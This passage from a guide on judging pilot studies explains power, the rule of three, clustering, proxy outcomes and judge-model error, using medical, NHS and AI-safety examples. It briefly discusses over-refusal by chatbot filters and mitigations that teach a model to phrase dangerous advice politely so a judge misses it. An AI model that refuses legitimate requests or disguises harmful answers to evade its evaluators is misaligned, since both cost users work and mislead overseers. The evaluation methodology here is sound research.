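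The working paper concluded that selective publication, made worse by low power, could account for the full gap. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to this and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, those in the journals more often involved contact in person, while the units relied more on letters and emails. The units were not repeating the journals' trials, so the comparison can't show how much any particular nudge's effect would shrink. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two other possible causes, how motivated people were beforehand and whether a nudge displaces other behaviour.

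People who know a field mainly from its publications can misjudge it badly. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average effect in the units' trials, the median forecast was 4 points. The median among practitioners, who had presumably seen many unremarkable results, was 1.95 points. It is therefore worth finding out how many similar pilots were run, and whether the others were published, before relying on one impressive pilot.

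### When a pilot finds no significant difference

In a small pilot, "no significant difference" usually means that there was too little data to tell whether the intervention made a difference. Officials sometimes misread it as "no difference".

Treating a non-significant difference as no difference is especially dangerous when the question is whether a measure causes harm. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots adapt to a user's state of mind, compared ordinary chatbots with chatbots that followed a prescribed policy for responding. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 answers under the policy and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points was not significant, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. The paper rightly does not claim that the policy reduces safety. Calling the policy safe would be just as wrong, because the data are compatible with almost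 16 additional failures per hundred answers.

Evaluators who want to claim safety can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The *PresenceBench* result would fail this test if the limit were 5 points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends such tests for studies of whether an AI system makes people better at causing harm. It also recommends 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Raising power from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more participants.

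Many tests of AI models fall far short of either standard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that eight widely used sets of test prompts had between 15% and 59% power to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. (The comparison is a little artificial, because one of the sets measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.) Detecting that fall with 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts for each of the two models.

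### Rare harms and the rule of three

A short pilot may record no cases of the harm that people fear most, even if the measure is unsafe.

A simple calculation gives the highest rate of harm that is reasonably compatible with a clean record. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, it has a probability 1 − p of causing none, and the probability of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

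> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n.

If no harm occurs in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 trials without harm and 0.6% after 500. A single case of harm raises it to about 4.7/n.

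In the 1990s surgeons were adopting keyhole surgery quickly, and some reported series of operations with no deaths or serious complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals. None had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. Surgeons would have considered a 12% rate unacceptable, but a small series with no such injuries could not rule it out.

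The rule also gives how large a pilot must be to exclude a given rate. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, a pilot needs about 30,000 uses with no cases. To show that it occurs in fewer than 1 in a million, the pilot needs about three million uses with no cases.

### How much a clean test should change a reader's mind

An upper limit shows which rates remain possible. It doesn't show how far a clean test should shift someone's opinion between a model that is safe enough and one that is not. For this Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a test of n prompts with no harmful answers, the formula is:

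> likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Here p₁ is the rate of harmful answers if the risk is elevated, and p₀ is the rate if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for either rate. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence from a clean test for p₀ over p₁.

AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how strongly a test of that size with no failures supports the acceptable failure rate over the elevated one, when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. The fifth column assumes the reader initially thought the two rates equally likely.

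| Elevated and acceptable rates | Chance of a clean test at the elevated rate | Chance at the acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability of elevated risk after a clean test | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

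If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean test is strong evidence against it, because a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 on average. A clean test barely changes the odds if the elevated rate is 0.1%, since no harmful answers is then the most likely result under either hypothesis.

When comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 favors the higher rate by a ratio of 1.54, which shifts opinion further than a clean test would. When comparing 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect more at the higher rate. Kaur concludes that it is a mistake to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, because they can be informative about common harms even when they provide almost no information about rare ones.

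### Why a high success rate is not enough

Testers who can adapt their attacks often find problems that a fixed list of prompts misses. Reports on such testing usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Whether a method with a high success rate makes a good test depends on how often it also succeeds against models whose risk is acceptable.

The same formula applies, with p₁ and p₀ as the method's success rates against models with elevated and acceptable risk. Suppose a team of experts succeeds against 90% of the risky models and 10% of the acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, so a single failed attempt is good evidence of safety. Suppose a second team also succeeds against 90% of the risky models, but against 85% of the acceptable ones. A failure by this team gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67. Even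 five independent failures by the second team give a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure by the first. If a team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would provide no evidence of safety.

These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to measure. Testers can estimate the first rate by trying their method on a positive control, a model they know is capable of the harm. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their method succeeds on them. The second rate is harder to estimate because testers need a model whose risk is known to be acceptable.

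All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. They raise the probability of a clean trial to the power n, which is valid only if each trial is effectively a fresh draw from the cases of interest. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial. To get a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the first expert learned.

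### Why 1,000 observations can count as 40

Patients in the same hospital share surgeons, equipment and record-keeping, so their outcomes tend to be alike. After the first few hundred patients, another patient from the same hospital adds little information about outcomes in other hospitals. Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as the patients in one hospital, a cluster. The intracluster correlation measures how alike outcomes are within clusters. It is 0 if patients in the same hospital are no more alike than patients in different ones, and 1 if everyone in a hospital has the same outcome.

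The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of observations:

> design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × intracluster correlation

Suppose a pilot introduces a safety checklist in one hospital and uses another as the control, with 500 patients in each. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range of the intracluster correlation for training delivered at clinical sites. This example uses 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 25.95 ≈ 39 independent ones.

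Adding patients at the same two hospitals barely helps. With this correlation, each hospital counts for at most 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 independent patients, so the two together count for at most 40, however many patients they treat. If the same 1,000 patients came from 50 hospitals with 20 patients each, the design effect would be only 1.95, and the patients would count for about 513 independent ones.

Even the figure of 39 overstates how much the two-hospital pilot can show, because with one hospital in each group, the data can't separate the effect of the checklist from any other difference between the hospitals. Statistical corrections for clustering are also unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of AI models, cites about 50 clusters as the standard minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to raise a false alarm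 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Pilots usually have even fewer clusters. Queen Mary University of London cites a review of British school-based pilots that found a median of 8 clusters and 274 pupils.

Even 50 clusters may be too few. *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs* simulated a test of a health programme in 50 clusters and found that statistically significant results would, on average, overstate the programme's effect on deaths twofold and its effect on children's weight for their age fourfold.

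Tests of AI models have the same problem when they reuse prompts. A model that refuses one request for a stolen password will probably refuse a hundred rewordings of it. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, measured how closely answers to the same prompt resembled each other, using 120 prompts with 20 answers each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. If 1,000 paraphrases of ten prompts resembled each other as closely, they would be equivalent to about 38 independent prompts. Finding no harm in all 1,000 would then rule out only harm rates above roughly 8%, whereas the rule of three would give 0.3% if the prompts were independent. This is a rough guide, because paraphrases may well be less alike than repeated answers to one prompt, but evaluators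 can measure the correlation in their own data.

The simplest remedy is to average the results for each prompt and treat the prompts as the observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how AI models acquire harmful behaviour, never treats separate answers to the same prompt as independent. Counting them as independent would have inflated the effective sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

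Published figures don't always make the correction possible. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 of the prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts that can lead to such a response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But they can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

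The design effect is the wrong correction when every cluster includes both conditions. If a developer sends the same ten prompts to a chatbot with and without a filter, the difficulty of each prompt affects both conditions and largely cancels out. Differences between two hospitals largely cancel out in the same way if each hospital randomly assigns its own patients to the two conditions. The comparison can then be quite precise for those prompts or hospitals, but ten prompts are still weak evidence of how the filter will perform on others.

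### Whether small pilots are worth running

Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, concludes that effects estimated in small pilots should play no formal part in deciding whether to run a full trial, except perhaps in combination with solid earlier evidence. In one planned pilot with 40 participants, the researchers would have gone on to a full trial if at least 15% responded to the treatment. But an observed rate of 15% in a group that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 29%. Sim also reports simulations of small pilots whose sponsors proceed whenever the estimated effect exceeds 0.25 standard deviations. They would proceed with 19% of treatments that have no effect and abandon 19% of treatments whose true effect is 0.5 standard deviations.

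A small pilot is poorly suited to measuring a modest effect, but it can still test an extreme claim. If a company says its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 5 out of 20 varied harmful requests get through, the claim is almost certainly false for requests of that kind. The 95% interval for the share that get through is about 11% to 47%. The driving pilot with 64 participants could not reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but it would have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.7. An estimate close to zero would rule out effects much above 0.5, which would be useful to know if the course's promoters had promised a dramatic improvement.

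Small pilots can also rule out very high rates of harm. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) considers how to screen additional treatments that might protect patients' hearing. If seven patients receive such a treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%, because at that rate all seven would keep their hearing only about 7% of the time. This result is enough to justify a larger study of the treatment, but not to justify giving it to everyone, because the true rate could still easily be 20%.

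Several pilots that are each too small to show whether an intervention works can be large enough together if their organisers measure the same outcome and publish every result. Pooling the results reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the bias caused by leaving out disappointing pilots.

Planners can work out before a pilot begins what its best possible result would show. A hospital that would not accept one additional death in 1,000 operations needs about 3,000 operations without such a death to rule out that rate. If it can run only 100, even a pilot with no additional deaths will not rule out a rate thirty times that high, and the hospital will need other evidence that the procedure is safe.

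## Checking whether the right outcome was measured

A hospital with only 100 operations in its pilot can't learn much from the number of deaths, so it will probably count something more common, such as infections or skipped safety steps. These are proxy outcomes, which evaluators measure in place of the harm of interest because they are easier or faster to measure, or happen more often. Even a pilot with a good control group and plenty of data can mislead, because the proxy may improve when the harm does not.

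### Why pilots use proxies

Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

The main reason to measure a proxy instead of the harm itself is that the trial can be smaller. A trial needs about 1,060 people in each group to have 80% power to detect a fall in the proxy from 8% to 5%. If the harm is a hundred times rarer and falls in the same proportion, from 0.08% to 0.05%, the trial needs about 113,000 in each group. Proxies also give quicker answers, since drivers slow down on the day a speed camera goes up but deaths take years to count. And some harms can't be allowed to happen in an experiment. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends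 that researchers who want to know whether AI helps people build weapons give volunteers acceptable tasks that require similar abilities.

Trials with proxies tend to be smaller and shorter, so Manyara and colleagues warn that they often provide too little information about an intervention's harms. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* cites a study of 324 cardiovascular trials, in which those with a proxy as the main outcome were more likely to report a benefit than those with an outcome that mattered directly to patients. Higher statistical power may explain some of that difference, but a reader can't assume that an improvement in the proxy means patients benefited too.

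### When a proxy can stand in for the harm

A proxy is trustworthy if the intervention's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the harm. A correlation between the proxy and the harm is not enough. Hospitals with tidy records may have fewer deaths because good managers achieve both, but a pilot that pays clerks to tidy the records will improve the proxy without preventing any deaths. An intervention can also affect the harm in ways the proxy doesn't capture, as when a drug lowers blood pressure but damages the liver.

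*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* describes three levels of evidence that agencies use to decide which treatments to fund. The table applies them to a chatbot, using hypothetical examples. The proxy is the share of harmful test requests the chatbot refuses, and the harm is misuse by real users.

| Level of evidence | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | The proxy lies on the path to the harm | A user who gets no instructions can't follow them |
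| Association between cases | Cases with a worse proxy have more of the harm | Chatbots that refuse less often have more misuse |
| Association between effects | Interventions that improve the proxy more also reduce the harm more | Across many past trials, the filters that raised refusals most also reduced misuse most |

The agencies give most weight to the last level, which usually requires a set of randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the harm. Blood pressure has this support. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* compares two protocols. One used a meta-analysis of trials to justify blood pressure as a proxy, while the other gave an inadequate justification for a measure of artery stiffness because it relied on correlation alone.

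Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for a proxy should be. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* explains that, under a standard the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a good proxy should correlate highly with the outcome and account for the treatment's whole effect on it. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that this standard may have made people too pessimistic about whether any proxy could qualify. An imperfect proxy can still be useful if evaluators acknowledge how uncertain its prediction of the outcome is.

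*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that a proxy task should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² (the share of the variation that the prediction explains) above, for example, 0.25. This standard is lenient, since a task that barely passes leaves almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Such a task may be enough to identify the more worrying of two models, but it is poor evidence that either is safe.

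### Heart drugs that improved the rhythm and increased deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and no longer pumps blood. Doctors therefore had good reason to think that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

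The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) summarises a pilot in 502 patients who had recently had a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. They received one of four drugs or a placebo for a year. The main measure of success was a reduction of more than 70% in extra beats, along with near-elimination of runs of them. Flecainide succeeded in 83% of patients and encainide in 70%, compared with 37% for the placebo. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the placebo's success, because the researchers had selected patients with high counts. Flecainide and encainide also had fewer adverse effects than the placebo.

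The pilot established feasibility, had a control group, and showed a large effect on its chosen outcome. But its 502 patients were divided into five groups, with only about 100 in each. If a drug raised the death rate from 3% to 7.7%, a comparison of two groups that size would have at most a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase.

The definitive study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), did measure deaths. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed (*Preliminary report*, 1989), so everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the proxy.

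Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about 46 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so counting only those would not have revealed the danger. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

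The proxy had the first two levels of evidence but not the third. CAST did not show that suppressing extra beats is harmful with every drug or in every patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied the finding too readily to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. A trial shows whether a proxy succeeds or fails only for the intervention and the people it tested.

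CAST is the best-known case but not the only one. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* notes that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose in a well-conducted trial but later left the European market. It also cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials, of which 17% used a proxy as the main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the proxy was valid.

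### Benchmark scores and work in a real laboratory

AI developers often use benchmarks as a proxy for danger. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The benchmark involved no beginners and no laboratory, so it did not test whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a virus, although the result seemed to suggest that it could.

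*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation. The trial studied a hazard (the help that AI gives to novices) rather than a mitigation, but it is relevant here because it directly tested how well a widely used proxy predicts what people can do.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples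 did not know which group each sample came from.

Four participants (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

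The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.
- Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the same comparison was 79.7% to 62.5% and was significant, though it is no longer fully randomised.
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks.
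- A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raises success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The benchmark was a poor guide to these results. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The University of Oxford describes a similar problem in a study of people who sought medical advice from chatbots. Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and the chatbots' answers mixed good and poor recommendations.

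The trial's outcome is also a proxy. Real misuse would be harder in one way, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined person could take longer and learn to use the models better. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the trial wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect. Much more capable models have come out since.

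A proxy may be more reliable in one direction than the other. According to the METR essay, companies could use these benchmarks to help rule out danger while models still scored below experts. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide a beginner, but a high score doesn't guarantee useful guidance. Now that models score so well, the essay proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Testing every release that way would be difficult, since four leading models came out during this one trial.

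The unfiltered models in the trial did not detectably raise the main outcome. If a developer had added a safety filter and compared novices who used the filtered and unfiltered models, the filter would therefore probably have made no detectable difference to that outcome, although a benchmark might have shown a large fall in dangerous answers.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Even a well-chosen outcome can mislead if the measurements are inaccurate. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication errors and staff report 20% of them. A safety campaign cuts the errors to 800 but also persuades staff to report 40% of them. Reported errors rise from 200 to 320, so the campaign appears to have failed.

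Pilots of AI mitigations often use a second AI model to judge whether answers are harmful, because people can't read millions of them. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate mixes correct flags and false alarms:

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

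Rearranging this gives the correction:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 might show a filter lowering the observed rate of harmful answers from 5% to 3%. The true rate before the filter was (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.98 − 1), or 3.4%. The true rate with the filter is 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1%. The filter removed two-thirds of the harmful answers, although the observed rate fell by only two-fifths. False alarms made up much of both observed rates, which made the improvement look smaller.

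This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, but a mitigation can easily change that. If it removes the blatant harmful answers and leaves the subtle ones, or teaches the model to phrase dangerous advice more politely, the judge will miss a larger share of the harmful answers that remain. In the table, the observed rate always falls from 5% to 3%, and only the judge's sensitivity with the filter on varies.

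| Sensitivity with the filter on | True rate before | True rate after | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 39% |
| 0.31 | 3.4% | 3.4% | None |

If sensitivity fell below 0.31, the filter would have increased harm while the judge reported a success.

Small errors in specificity also matter when harm is rare. With a sensitivity of 0.9 throughout, the same observed rates would mean that the filter had eliminated harmful answers if specificity were 0.97, but only halved them if it were 0.99. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, evaluators need experts to grade about 750 harmless answers.

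Evaluators can check the judge by having people grade a random sample of answers from each condition, without knowing which condition an answer came from or what the judge decided. The sample has to include answers the judge passed, because its misses are among them. Evaluators can then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately with and without the mitigation. This helps only to the extent that the graders agree with each other, and they often disagree.

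### An advice filter with 2,302 participants

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups, and each person talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, under different instructions to the chatbot, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no better than that of the hobby group.

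A smaller AI model checked every reply before participants saw it. If it flagged a reply as potentially harmful, the system generated a new one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that 0.09% of all replies had contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one of these replies.

Pareto, a company that helped to build the filter, went further and claimed in *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety* that with the filter "zero harmful messages were delivered". The evidence doesn't support this, because the manual review covered only the replies that the filter had flagged, so it could find false alarms but not harmful replies that the filter missed. Luettgau and colleagues report no human check of the replies that the filter let through, so the claim means only that the filter stopped every harmful reply it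 recognised.

No participant reported exposure to harmful or distressing content, and this evidence does not depend on the filter. However, someone who receives plausible but wrong advice about a medicine may have no way of knowing it is wrong.

The filter's test results don't justify the claim either. It classified 96% of 440 test examples correctly. If it also caught 96% of harmful replies, it would miss about one for every 24 it caught, which might mean one more affected participant in this study. If it caught only half of the harmful replies in real conversations, there would be roughly 22 more affected participants.

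Real conversations were probably harder for the filter to classify than the test examples. Experts had graded AI-generated examples from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), but the 440 test examples excluded level 2, the ambiguous middle, and the examples on which the experts disagreed most. Agreement between experts was weak to begin with. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 for mental health to 0.35 for medical advice. A version of the filter trained to predict all five levels was right 70% of the time.

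The study also had no group without the filter, since it was designed to study advice. So it can't show whether the filter improved anyone's wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues warn against concluding that AI advice is generally safe.

Pareto's title refers to another finding, that instructing the chatbot to be careful did not reduce the rate of harmful advice. The study had too few cases for this to be strong evidence that such instructions don't help. The groups with detailed safety instructions had about 1,020 people in total, as did the groups with minimal ones. If the detailed instructions had halved the share of people affected, from 1% to 0.5%, a simple comparison would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Pareto also lists 22 affected people under minimal instructions and about 22 under detailed ones, but the whole study had only 22.

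Independent experts could test the claim about the filter by grading a random sample of the replies that participants received. If they found nothing harmful in about 3,300 independent replies, the rule of three would put the upper limit on harmful replies at 0.09%, the same as the rate that the filter caught. They would need a much larger sample to rule out a much lower rate.

### Costs that a pilot should also count

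The safety instructions also made the chatbot offer fewer suggestions per reply. This is a drawback only if the missing suggestions were useful. If a pilot counts only harmful answers, a chatbot that refuses to answer anything will get a perfect score.

**Refused legitimate requests.** When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be legitimate, even if the filter is accurate. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 blocks 900 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for each harmful one. With a specificity of 0.999, the ratio is about one to one. According to the METR essay, such refusals are likely to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists. False alarms matter less if they only lead to a different reply, as in the advice study.

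**The harm may have moved elsewhere.** Blocked users may turn to another chatbot, and drivers may avoid a speed camera by taking a side road. The best way to detect this is to measure the harm across the whole area or population where it could reappear, for example by counting collisions on nearby roads too. Developers can ask a sample of users what they did after a refusal.

If the first filter blocks 20,880 of every million requests and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 700 hours. A three-minute checklist takes 1,000 hours over 20,000 operations. This staff time often goes unnoticed in a pilot because enthusiastic staff take on the extra work or a temporary grant funds it. Evaluators should record the hours and ask what the staff would otherwise have done with them.

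Measuring all of this raises the risk of a false positive. If a pilot tracks 20 independent outcomes and the intervention affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. Evaluators should therefore name the main harm and the most important costs before the pilot starts, which also makes it harder to switch outcomes after seeing the results. Manyara and colleagues encourage researchers who rely on a proxy to record the real outcome as well, even in a trial too small to draw conclusions about it, because later studies can combine these data to test whether the proxy is reliable.

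## Checking whether the pilot was designed to succeed

Naming the main outcome in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. But organisers make other choices before collecting data, such as where to run the pilot, who delivers the intervention and how much help those people get. These choices can produce a success that an ordinary hospital or company could not repeat, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

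### What the organisers wanted from the pilot

Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, studied three English health and social care pilots of the late 2000s through 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. Independent academics evaluated all three, and two included randomised trials, so these pilots were at the rigorous end of government practice. Evidence of effectiveness was still only one of four purposes that Ettelt and colleagues identified:

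- Experimentation tests whether a policy works, which makes sense only if officials are genuinely unsure.
- Early implementation introduces a policy in some places as the first step towards national coverage.
- Demonstration uses the most capable places to show others how to run the policy.
- Learning works out how to deliver a policy whose details are unsettled.

A demonstration needs the best sites available, whereas an experiment that will guide a national decision needs typical ones. If officials choose sites for a demonstration and later cite the result as if it came from an experiment, they will probably overestimate the policy's effect elsewhere.

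A pilot's purpose can also change partway through. The Individual Budgets pilots randomly assigned people who needed social care to receive either the usual services or a budget to buy their own. Less than a year after the pilots began, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Staff then had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to the control group why they couldn't have one yet.

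*Policy piloting as policy learning* (Ettelt and Mays, 2014) reports that the Department of Health had set aside £60 million for the Partnerships for Older People Projects. In this programme, 29 local partnerships set up more than 600 projects to keep older people out of hospital. The evaluators had planned to study which kinds of project suited which places. The department then asked them to measure the overall impact, when it was too late to select control groups, so they had to construct a comparison from a national household survey.

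The Whole System Demonstrators tested devices that monitor patients at home, in a randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants. While the trial was running, the department also funded a network that encouraged NHS organisations to consider buying such devices. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that a main reason for running such an ambitious trial was to convince sceptical professionals. This motive gives the people who commissioned the trial a reason to choose conditions that favour the devices and to play down a bad result. It doesn't invalidate the trial, because a randomised trial can still produce a result they didn't want.

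One simple check is whether the decision to adopt the intervention came before the pilot's results, since the results could not then have informed it. At a seminar summarised in the Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), Philip Davies, who had worked on Jowell's review of government pilots, said that ministers would often announce a pilot and the policy's national introduction at the same time.

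### By what measure the NHS vanguards succeeded

Between 2015 and 2018, 50 "vanguard" sites in England tried new ways of organising care, most of them meant to coordinate hospitals, GPs, care homes and social services. According to the National Audit Office's *Developing new care models through NHS vanguards* (2018), NHS England invested £329 million directly in the sites and predicted net savings of £324 million a year by 2020–21. In its 2019 long-term plan, NHS England cited the programme as a success that had "made a positive impact on emergency admissions", and illustrated this with a bar chart.

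In *‘Success’ in policy piloting*, Checkland, Hammond and colleagues (2021) traced the chart to an internal evaluation that NHS England had not published. They also found that the measures of success changed halfway through the pilot. The sites could initially set their own objectives, but NHS England then made funding for the final year depend on reducing emergency admissions and the average length of hospital stays.

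The verdict depends heavily on which outcome a reader looks at:

| Outcome | What evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | Slightly slower growth than elsewhere, late in the programme and mainly at the care-home sites |
| Length of hospital stay | No effect |
| Models that other areas could copy | Only the care-home model spread widely |
| Savings | Unknown, because there were no records of what each site spent or saved |
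| Cost of hospital and specialist care, at two sites | A rise of about £74 per registered patient per year in Salford and £45 in South Somerset |
| Health and patient experience, at the same two sites | No statistically significant effect |

The first three findings come from Checkland and colleagues. The finding on savings comes from the *National evaluation of the Vanguard new care models programme*, which puts the total cost at £357 million, including £60 million for support and evaluation. The last two come from *Does prevention-focused integration lead to the triple aim?*, which covers only two sites and so is weak evidence about the other 48. A follow-up, *What remains after the money ends?*, found that emergency admissions continued to grow more slowly in vanguard areas for a while after the programme ended, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

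NHS England's claim about emergency admissions was therefore broadly right, though the effect was modest and probably temporary. Its wider claim of success is much weaker, because the programme was supposed to produce standard models that other areas could adopt quickly, and it mostly did not.

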